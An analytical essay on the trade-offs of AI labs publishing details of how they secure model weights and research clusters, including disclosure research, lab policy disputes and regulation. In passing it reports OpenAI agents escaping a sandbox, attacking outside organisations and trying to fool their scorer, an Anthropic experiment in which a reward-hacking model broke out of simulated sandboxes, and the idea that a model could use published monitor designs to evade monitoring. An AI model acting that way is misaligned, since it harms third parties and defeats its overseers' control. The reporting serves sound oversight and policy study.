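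The method classified about 77% of the statements correctly. Always guessing "breach" would have been right 56% of the time, so the wording did carry some information. But half of the companies were chosen because they had been breached, and breaches are much rarer among companies in general. If 2% of companies had a breach in a given year, the risk would be about 6% for those whose statements the method classified as "breach" and 0.5% for the others.

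These results count against a simple version of the fear that mentioning defences attracts attacks, but they don't show that writing about precautions prevents attacks. Wang and colleagues read the statements as clues to what companies know about their own security, and a company that has taken precautions has more of them to describe. The results are much weaker evidence about publishing technical detail, because the companies generally kept their specific policies out of the reports.

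When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made companies disclose more about cybersecurity, critics warned that the disclosures would be a "road map" for hackers. The SEC replied in the Federal Register (2023) that research had not so far shown that more detailed disclosures lead to more attacks. It cited a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, which found no statistically significant relation between how specific a company's disclosure was and whether it later had an incident.

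A result like that can mean there is no effect or the study was too small to detect one. The SEC also pointed out that the research covered disclosures made under older, looser rules. Uniform disclosures might make it easier for attackers to compare companies and pick out the weak ones than it was when each company chose what to write.

The SEC therefore exempted the details it thought most dangerous to disclose. After a serious incident, a company has to describe the material impact, but it can leave out technical information about its systems and weaknesses if disclosing it would hamper the company's response. Gerding (2023), an SEC official, said the exemption balances the need for disclosure against the risk of giving attackers a road map. Peirce (2023), a commissioner who opposed the rule, thought the rule still served "would-be hackers" better than investors, since it required details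 about how companies manage cyber risk and who does the work.

The new annual cybersecurity disclosures may provide better data. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026) analysed 3,440 of them and found that their length and specificity varied a good deal. Company size, financial performance, exposure to lawsuits and what similar companies wrote all helped explain the differences. Anyone who uses the disclosures to predict breaches will have to allow for such factors, because a large company may both write more and attract more attackers.

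One study did find that a disclosure was followed by more breaches, but the disclosure was about what there was to steal, not how it was protected. Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, found that companies that mentioned having trade secrets were more likely to suffer a later theft of data. The increase averaged about 30%, according to the American Accounting Association, even though the companies didn't reveal what the secrets were. The increase was largest for young companies, companies with few employees and those in competitive industries.

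Companies that mention trade secrets may also have better ones, so the mention itself may not have attracted the thieves. If it did, then with 30% more attacks and *r* at 20%, the fixes would have to lower the chance of success by about 36%, instead of 17%, to break even. A security post seems unlikely to attract many more attacks on the leading AI labs, since what they have is already well known. A product launch probably attracts more thieves than any security post. The finding is more relevant to a small lab with an unannounced breakthrough, or to a risk report that reveals an unreleased model, as Anthropic's did with Model 2.

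The closest evidence on the effect of describing a security gap publicly comes from software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy. The total number of attacks did not change, so full disclosure mostly made them happen earlier, when fewer defenders would have installed a fix, which is a good reason to repair a gap before describing it.

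### What AI tools change

AI tools make it easier to collect scattered facts about a company. An attacker once had to read hundreds of job advertisements, conference talks and staff profiles to work out which software a lab used, but an AI agent can now do most of that in an afternoon. Leaving such facts out of a security post therefore does less to hide them than it used to.

The same tools make a confirmed product name more useful to attackers. In 2024, knowing that a lab ran gVisor helped only people who had a way to break it or the skill to find one. Now an attacker with a model as capable as OpenAI's agents were in July can have it search gVisor's published code for vulnerabilities. So for product names, AI lowers *r* because the attacker could have found the name anyway, but also raises it because the attacker can do more with the name.

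Suppose that, in Anderson's example, AI lets both sides do 100 hours' worth of testing in one hour. The attacker who needed 1,000 hours to find one of the million rare bugs now needs about 11, even after the defender has used the same tools for a million hours. By then the defender has removed roughly 10% of the bugs instead of 0.1%, which improves the software a lot but gives very little protection against this attacker. The defender gains the advantage only after removing nearly all the bugs, so people or models also have to write, check and install the fixes.

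Labs have an advantage here because they can give their own models the full design, the source code and permission to attack, while outsiders have only what is public. If tools such as those OpenAI is building work well, a lab will need outside readers less to find its mistakes, so *f* will fall too, and publishing technical detail will be harder to justify as a way of getting free advice.

Faster attackers also shorten the time a lab has to act on the advice it gets. In the two-year example above, the lab had more than ten months to finish its fixes. If agents could exploit the published details within days, most attacks would come soon after publication, and the lab would have to make the fixes before it published.

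Secrets that an attacker can uncover by trial and error lose value as well. An AI agent can keep trying without getting bored, and thousands can probe at once and share what they learn, as OpenAI's did. This is an extreme case of what Swire calls repeated attack. But a hidden detector can still detect failed attempts, so secrecy about detection may become more valuable and other secrecy less so.

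A lab's own models may also use what it publishes about detection to attack it. Their training data, which includes text from the web, can contain the lab's security posts, and some models can search for posts that it doesn't contain. If a model tried to fool a monitor, as OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer, a published description of how the monitor works would make that easier.

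## What do other labs and the public gain from disclosure?

Labs that publish their security designs take on at least some of these risks, and most of the benefits they hope for go to others. When OpenAI described its research clusters in June 2024, it said it hoped to help other AI labs and security professionals protect their own systems. It mentioned in the same sentence that it was hiring, so the post was also a recruiting notice.

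Anthropic's conclusion to its May 2025 report on ASL-3 was more about public debate than about helping other security teams. The company wanted to inform discussion among developers, policymakers, civil society and the public, and it asked for feedback. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, Anthropic also publishes key materials so that outsiders can examine what it does.

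After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote *The Defender's Window* (2026) for a much wider audience. He outlined how OpenAI was defending itself, hoping to help other organisations, and listed ten steps they could take. For example, a company can start by letting an AI agent review security alerts that staff have already resolved, while people still make every decision. Several steps recommend OpenAI's own products, though Brockman says competitors' tools would also work. He asked labs, security vendors and others to share confirmed findings, fixes and playbooks.

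If a lab publishes how it secures its research infrastructure, other defenders might copy what works, and outsiders might hold the lab to what it said. Both depend on whether readers can tell that the lab's account is true.

### Has anyone copied a published control?

OpenAI described a rule that blocks outgoing traffic by default in June 2024, and Anthropic announced the same rule for its own clusters in August 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have copied it from OpenAI. It doesn't credit OpenAI, and the announcements came more than two years apart. Security engineers have also recommended this rule for sensitive networks for many years, so Anthropic's team surely knew about it already. OpenAI's post may still have helped indirectly.

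The origins of other controls are equally unclear. Anthropic argued for two-party control in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, eleven months before OpenAI described its own approval rule, but banks and armies used such rules long before either company existed. RAND listed bandwidth limits before Anthropic described its own, so Microsoft and the SL5 Task Force could have taken the idea from RAND instead.

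Most of the borrowing the labs acknowledge is their own, from general standards. Anthropic says that many of its ASL-3 controls follow established practices, and it cites NIST's catalogues and SLSA, a framework for proving where a piece of software came from. Neither lab's account names a cloud provider or standards body that adopted one of its controls, though a provider or standards body could have done so without telling the lab. Security staff from both labs also contributed directly to the SL5 draft.

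A small lab probably has more to learn from these documents than a large one. In October 2024 Anthropic published the controls it planned for ASL-3, including fake model weights as decoys, tools that let researchers work without direct access to real weights, and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. A company with three security engineers could make its own fake weights in an afternoon. Its engineers could also show the list to a chief executive who thinks they are asking for too much. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

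There is much better evidence that labs learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic says it also learned from the disclosure that it had to strengthen the sandbox itself, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed one. It moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for ways out.

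Anthropic also used the details of OpenAI's incident in an experiment. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, then put the model into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment is a clear example of one lab benefiting from another's disclosure, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details.

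Incident reports are probably more useful than descriptions of controls because they contain more new information. Security engineers already know to block outgoing traffic, but they may not know that a package service like theirs has just let agents onto the internet. Once they find out, they can check their own.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the principles behind such policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Both frameworks did come after Anthropic's, although Google DeepMind's came eight months later, in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading labs for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's policy probably wasn't the only cause. The labs also copied a type of document, in which dangerous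 capabilities trigger stronger protections, rather than any particular way of securing a cluster.

### The dispute over "insiders"

On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote in the standard and called the change a minor revision. According to its change log, the old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

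Critics thought the exclusion was significant. Outsiders didn't know how many employees it covered, and the timing suggested that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it couldn't meet it. Critics also pointed out that the simplest way for employees to judge their company's security is to ask how easily they could steal the weights themselves, and that they lose this test if the standard doesn't require protection against them. Anthropic may have met the old standard all along, for instance through temporary measures, but outsiders couldn't tell.

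The critics could at least see what had changed, because Anthropic published the new version of the policy with a marked-up comparison. A lab that quietly replaced the old text would have been much harder to criticise.

A longer argument followed in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued that the company was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk, reasoned as follows:

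- The ASL-3 standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many ordinary data centres, so copies of the weights are there too.
- A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team of spies almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by having someone alter the access logs.
- A competent team with that much access could read the weights from a machine's memory.

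Habryka supported the last step with a paper by Anthropic on protecting models while they run, since most of the measures it recommends were not yet standard in data centres. He didn't think such a theft was likely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He mainly worried that the policy would mean nothing if Anthropic could ignore it.

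Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all the company's deployments, including those in the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said instead that the attack was out of scope because people at a partner company who have access to weights also count as insiders. He cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support him. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their own partners.

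Habryka said everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic and didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

This showed that the policy excludes more people than Karnofsky had thought. The text excludes anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who repairs Amazon's servers. Karnofsky had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, and even after asking around he didn't know why the text was broader. On his reading, the technician is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic must be able to stop the technician. He had the impression that it could,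 but said that this wasn't his judgment to make and that he didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

Another participant defended the cloud companies by pointing to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that Amazon's own staff cannot access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers have often broken into hardware they can physically handle. The review is good evidence that Nitro stops an Amazon employee working through software, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team with a senior executive's permission to take a server apart.

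The exchange established that Anthropic claims to make no exceptions for its cloud partners and that the footnote was badly worded, but not whether someone at a data centre could copy the weights. Anthropic's staff could explain what the company had promised, but to show that it had kept the promise, they would have had to reveal details they weren't willing to publish.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version of the policy, but that the dispute was one more reason to think so much specific detail was a bad idea. Three months later, Anthropic replaced its lists of required controls with broader goals. The dispute was at most a small part of the reason, but it shows that labs may write less precisely if they are held to precise wording.

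In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic suggests another way to handle Habryka's case. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that all developers defend against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by one would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. At the same threshold, it recommends controls on a lab's own staff, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

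### What critics can and can't change

In an undated essay, AI Lab Watch argues that no leading company has a credible plan to secure its most important weights. The policies it reviewed aimed at roughly SL3 or SL4, even for models that could greatly speed up AI research. If a thief can take such a model immediately, its developer can't slow down to make it safer without falling behind whoever has the copy. AI Lab Watch thinks this calls for SL5, which would take years to prepare and slow a lab's research, so no company will do it alone.

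AI Lab Watch therefore wanted labs to say what security they would choose if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it. It also predicted that labs would probably abandon their existing plans. In February 2026 Anthropic did something close to both. It began publishing its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the industry, including security at about SL4 for models that automate AI research. It also dropped its earlier approach, under which a future ASL-4 standard would have protected weights from states. Anthropic said that the protections for its higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

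A reader can fairly call this a broken promise or an honest correction. A commitment with a heavy penalty can make a company less frank about whether the commitment applies, and outsiders couldn't easily see this drawback in the old promise. The earlier policy required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the protections a model needed, and Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

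The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but wrote after the August 2026 report that he had been wrong. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report, but he wouldn't have expected Anthropic to disclose them. The report also made him somewhat less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. This suggests the report was informative, since readers would learn little from a document that could only reassure them.

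His review also shows how little power readers have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but it did not do so in August. Mowshowitz says he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally, because he expects labs to change a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it. Critics can embarrass a lab, and their arguments may reach employees and legislators who can do more. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that gives its staff a way to ask informally about possible violations, so an employee who reads an outside criticism can raise it there.

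### Claims that someone could catch out

A security claim that is easy to make and impossible to check is weak evidence, because an insecure lab can make it too. Suppose readers think that half of all labs are secure, and every secure lab says it is. If a share *w* of the insecure labs say the same, the chance that a lab making the claim is secure is 1/(1 + *w*). If all the insecure labs make the claim, that chance stays at 50%. If only a quarter of them do, it rises to 80%, and if one in twenty does, to about 95%.

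Whether an insecure lab falsely claims to be secure depends on how much it would gain, how likely it is to get caught and how much it would then lose. If the claim wins a $10 million contract and exposure would cost $100 million, lying is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is 5% but not when it is 20%. So a lab that wants to be believed has to make its claims easier to check. AI Lab Watch noted that this is hard for security because a company can't simply choose to demonstrate how secure it is, and that its competitors will therefore reasonably suspect it of cutting corners.

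Expensive actions are one partial substitute. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. A lab that didn't care about security would be unlikely to do this. But the pause shows only that OpenAI took the problem seriously, and a lab can spend heavily on a design that still has a vulnerability. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on OpenAI's word that the pause happened, although hundreds of employees would know if it hadn't.

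Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in June 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that it can't read the requests, and it built the system so that outsiders can test much of that promise. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone sends a request only after the server proves that it is running a version in the log.

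Apple also publishes the software images, so researchers can take them apart and look for ways they could leak data. It gives researchers a virtual version of the server to run on a Mac and offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks. If Apple secretly installed software that copied requests, it would have to either put that software in the log, where researchers could find it, or leave it out, and then phones wouldn't send it requests. This makes it risky for Apple to lie deliberately about the software, but users still have to trust Apple's chips, and a published program can contain flaws that nobody has noticed.

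### What a research cluster could let people check

Private Cloud Compute only answers users' requests, which makes it much easier to secure than a cluster that trains models. Every server runs the same limited software and keeps no data from a request after answering it, and Apple's engineers have no general way to log in and inspect what is running. A research cluster has to store weights for months and run code that someone wrote that morning, and its users often need to inspect a job to see why it failed. A lab couldn't publish all of that code without giving away its algorithmic insights.

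Outsiders also can't enforce a lab's promises the way an iPhone enforces Apple's. The phone holds the data and can simply not send it. The weights on a research cluster already belong to the lab, so an outsider who objects to the software has nothing to withhold.

Some parts of a cluster, such as the sandbox around researchers' code and the equipment that limits outgoing traffic, change slowly enough to check, even though the code itself changes every day.

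| Claim | What a lab could let outsiders check | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risky code runs in a strong sandbox | The sandbox software, and proof from each machine that it runs that version | That every risky job goes into the sandbox |
| Data can leave only slowly | A timed transfer of a test file; the device that sets the limit | That there is no other way out |
| Two people approve each request for weights | A log that the lab can't alter later | That nobody got in without making a request |
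| Staff would notice a theft | How long hired attackers can copy a dummy file as large as the weights before someone stops them | That the result would be the same next month |

The log could work without revealing who asked for what. Each day the lab would publish a fingerprint of its approval records, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. An auditor who later saw the records could recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. This would expose any changes the lab made after an incident, but not entries it left out before publishing the fingerprint.

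The result of the dummy theft would probably teach outsiders the most. Anthropic's bandwidth limits work only if someone notices a slow leak, and no description of its monitoring can show how quickly that happens. A result such as "the testers copied 3% of the file before we stopped them" would be useful to the public but not very useful to a thief, as long as the lab didn't disclose how it detected the testers. A figure of 100% would be embarrassing, so a lab's willingness to publish the result whatever it was would also be informative.

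### Do investors reward it?

If investors valued security disclosure, labs would have a selfish reason to publish. The best-known evidence is from Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010), who studied what American companies chose to say about information security in their annual reports. They compared 1,641 annual observations of companies that said something with 19,266 of companies that didn't. After allowing for the companies' finances, they found that companies that wrote about security tended to have higher share prices. The gap between traders' buying and selling prices for their shares was also narrower, which usually means traders are less worried about what they don't know.

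The companies chose whether to disclose, so the higher prices may have another cause. For example, a well-run company may be worth more and also write a fuller annual report. The statements were also mostly general, so the study doesn't give reason to think that investors would pay extra for the kind of detail in OpenAI's 2024 post, let alone for a test result. If a vague statement raises the share price just as much, a company that cares only about its share price has no reason to publish more detail.

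The study would be hard to repeat for AI labs because there are only a few of them, and news about a new model or data centre would obscure any reaction to a security post. Large investors can also ask a lab about its security in private. Business customers may care more because they have to decide whether to trust the lab with their data, but they have reason to ask about the systems that hold that data, which usually don't include the research cluster.

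### Does the most open lab get the most criticism?

There is some evidence that disclosure exposes a lab to criticism. In August 2026 The Next Web ran a headline about 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic had processed with its bioweapon filters off. The article drew on Anthropic's own risk report, and the gap had lasted about eleven months. A lab that kept quiet about the same gap would have avoided the headline. Habryka's complaint, too, was possible only because Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it could stop.

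An AI lab that lists its security faults can look less secure than one that publishes nothing, because labs can't prove how secure they are and many readers assume the silent lab has fewer faults. If labs could prove it and readers didn't make that assumption, silence should in theory look worse. Suppose ten labs deserve security scores from 1 to 10. If none of them publishes, readers assume each has the average score, 5.5. When the best lab publishes its 10, the average for the silent labs falls to 5, which gives the labs with scores of 6 to 9 a reason to publish. That lowers the average again, and so on until only the worst lab has nothing to gain from publishing.

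Specialist critics make this mistake less often. AI Lab Watch complained that Google DeepMind gave no details that would make its security plans credible, and that OpenAI's standard was too vague to tell whether the company met it. But critics and journalists can write about a 186-page risk report for weeks, much longer than they can about a vague paragraph.

The criticism hasn't stopped Anthropic from publishing, and its August report was franker than the one in February. It has its own reasons to continue. Anthropic says that writing an earlier report on its safeguards improved its understanding of the risks. It also hopes that publicising the gaps between its own security and what it recommends for the industry will lead to better public policy, so admitting that it can't stop a state attacker helps it argue for government action. A smaller lab with less influence in Washington would gain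 less from the same admission.

Labs would be penalised less for candour if journalists and regulators asked every lab the same questions. After Anthropic disclosed that its filters had been off for contractors, for example, journalists and regulators could have asked OpenAI, Google and Meta whether their filters had ever been off, and for how long. Journalists could then have reported any refusal to answer.

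## Who should see the details that are not published?

A regulator with legal powers can require a lab to answer questions about its security that the lab could refuse to answer for a journalist, and can keep the answers confidential. A lab can therefore give the full details to a few people who can act on them, such as regulators, and publish a summary for everyone else.

The unpublished details could go to a regulator, an auditing firm, a security agency or another lab. A regulator can ask every lab the same questions and fine one that breaks the rules. An auditor can test whether the controls work but usually can't make the lab fix them. A security agency may know which labs a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into, and how. Another lab can check its own cluster for a newly reported flaw the same day.

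None of these outsiders needs all the details. A regulator can judge whether a lab has alarms on its weight storage without knowing how many gigabytes set them off, and hired attackers give a more realistic test if they don't know the threshold either. Labs already apply least privilege to their own staff, and the same rule makes sense for outsiders.

### What California lets labs hold back

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

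The law sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't mention algorithmic insights. But it prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework, except statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework under the law that describes how it protects weights. If that description were false, the state's Attorney General could sue the company. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a large lab would probably worry more about the publicity.

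A company may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company might usefully explain, for example, that it removed two paragraphs about alarm thresholds because a thief who knew the thresholds could stay below them. If it writes only "removed for security reasons", readers learn almost nothing, and it isn't clear that the law forbids such a brief explanation.

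The redaction clause doesn't give any official a right to read the unredacted copy. The Attorney General could presumably demand it during an investigation, so the copy is mainly useful as evidence after something has gone wrong. California lawmakers considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the Attorney General access to each developer's unredacted safety and security protocol, as LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature dropped the audits before it passed the bill.

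Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these through a records request. The summaries cover what a model might do inside the company, such as getting around oversight, and don't have to describe how the company guards its weights.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. (Other parts of the definition cover catastrophic harm and some kinds of deception by models.) If an intelligence service copied a lab's best model and used it quietly, the lab might never have to tell California.

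Some employees already know what the lab has redacted, so they can report some problems that outside readers can't see. The law protects certain employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that the published account of weight security is false can therefore report it without waiting for an audit.

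### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is much closer to SB 53 than the first and uses the same $500 million threshold. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and all frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster notes that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

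MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill would have let the state's Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol while the public got a redacted one. The most important change for unpublished details in the final version is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead.

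That office might scrutinize the details closely. The department already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, and the Act gives it broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). How much unredacted detail it sees may depend on the rules it writes.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

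The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

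Under the Code's chapter on security, each company sets its own "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its security should stop. The chapter doesn't require any RAND level. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names RAND's 2024 study only as an example of guidance a company might compare its measures with.

However, the company's goal must at least cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, described in the glossary as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That description almost exactly matches RAND's criminal syndicate, the outside attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. The Code has in effect adopted that part of SL3's aim without using its name or its list of measures.

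The Code also requires the goal to cover insiders, and its glossary's examples include senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that copy their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard seems to conflict with this, because it excludes insiders who have or can get access to weights. The public can't tell whether Anthropic gave the AI Office a broader goal than the one it published or reads the Code more narrowly.

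An appendix lists specific measures for unreleased weights:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
- a check at least every six months of who and what may access the weights
- background checks on people who could read or change them

A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. The rule on outside security reviews is weaker, because a company needs one only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and few security chiefs will say that about their own team.

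By the time a company puts a model on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a report that states the Security Goal, describes all the security measures and explains how they meet the goal. The report must also include any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. It publishes a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the measures only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

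A company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it to. That exception could grow, because RAND and the SL5 Task Force both expect labs to need help from government agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states. If an American lab builds its defences with classified US help, it may be unable to describe its best protections to the office.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
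|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| What the public sees about weight security | How the company approaches it, with redactions | A framework, broadly as in California | A high-level summary, where necessary |
| What the regulator receives | Summaries of risks from internal use | A disclosure statement and incident reports | A report on all security measures |
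| When a company must report stolen weights | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Critical safety incidents only | Within five days of learning of a serious breach |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales |

The EU rules give a regulator by far the most detail, but the regulator needs enough staff to read it. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. With ten companies, six-monthly updates could mean 20 or more reports a year. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. The drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit. They had also warned that EU pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit the best technical people, who would include anyone able to spot a flaw in a cluster's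 network design.

### Models that never reach the market

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a more basic problem, because the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. Article 55's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The two positions may be compatible. If a company eventually sells a model, its duties could apply from the start of training, but if it never sells the model, they may not apply at all. Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees the Act as product legislation and says experts haven't agreed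 on what the AI Office is allowed to do about a model before its release.

This matters a great deal for research clusters. Even for a model the Act clearly covers, the AI Office may not get the security report until the model goes on sale, after the months of greatest secrecy. It might never get one for an exploratory model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

California's law plainly covers unreleased models, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, but it lets labs keep the details from the regulator. The EU's regulator does get the details, though the EU's law may not cover unreleased models. The EU could fix this by requiring the report when a lab starts using a model internally instead of when the model goes on sale.

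### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

A regulator has an advantage over the readers of a blog post because it can demand a second answer. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their models' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One of the questions was whether models run in environments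 they can't break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations.

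The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the law covers that. However, the Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. If the Act required that report, it must cover at least some events during testing.

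### Showing the redacted text to a reviewer

A lab can also let outsiders see the text it redacts even when no law requires it. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic removed some text from the public version, either because it would help people misuse a model or because it was commercially sensitive and its value to the public didn't justify releasing it.

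Anthropic showed all of the redacted text to METR and to an internal team whose job is to challenge its safety claims. It asked both whether the redactions were appropriate and published their reviews with the report. METR also received some evidence that Anthropic left out of the report altogether, including further details about training that might have made the model's written reasoning less honest.

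A reader of a redacted report can't tell whether a black bar covers a password or an embarrassing fact, but a reviewer who has read the full text can say which kind of information was removed without revealing it. Such a review puts little burden on the lab, and it would work as well for a security design as for a report on a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the unredacted report is true, because the reviewer still depends on what the lab wrote down.

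Access to the systems themselves can reveal more than a summary. In 2026, outside reviewers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in it that no one could have found from a summary. OpenAI's own staff could have found them earlier.

### Who picks the reviewer?

In these voluntary reviews, the lab decides whom to invite, what reviewers may examine and often what they may publish. Even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to soften criticism if they hope to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their July investigation at OpenAI, but OpenAI still set the period they could examine.

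A lab that can choose its reviewers can also hide the reviews it doesn't like. Suppose a lab with weak security has a 20% chance of passing any one review. If it commissions three and discloses only a favourable one, its chance of having at least one pass to report rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³), provided the reviewers' errors are independent.

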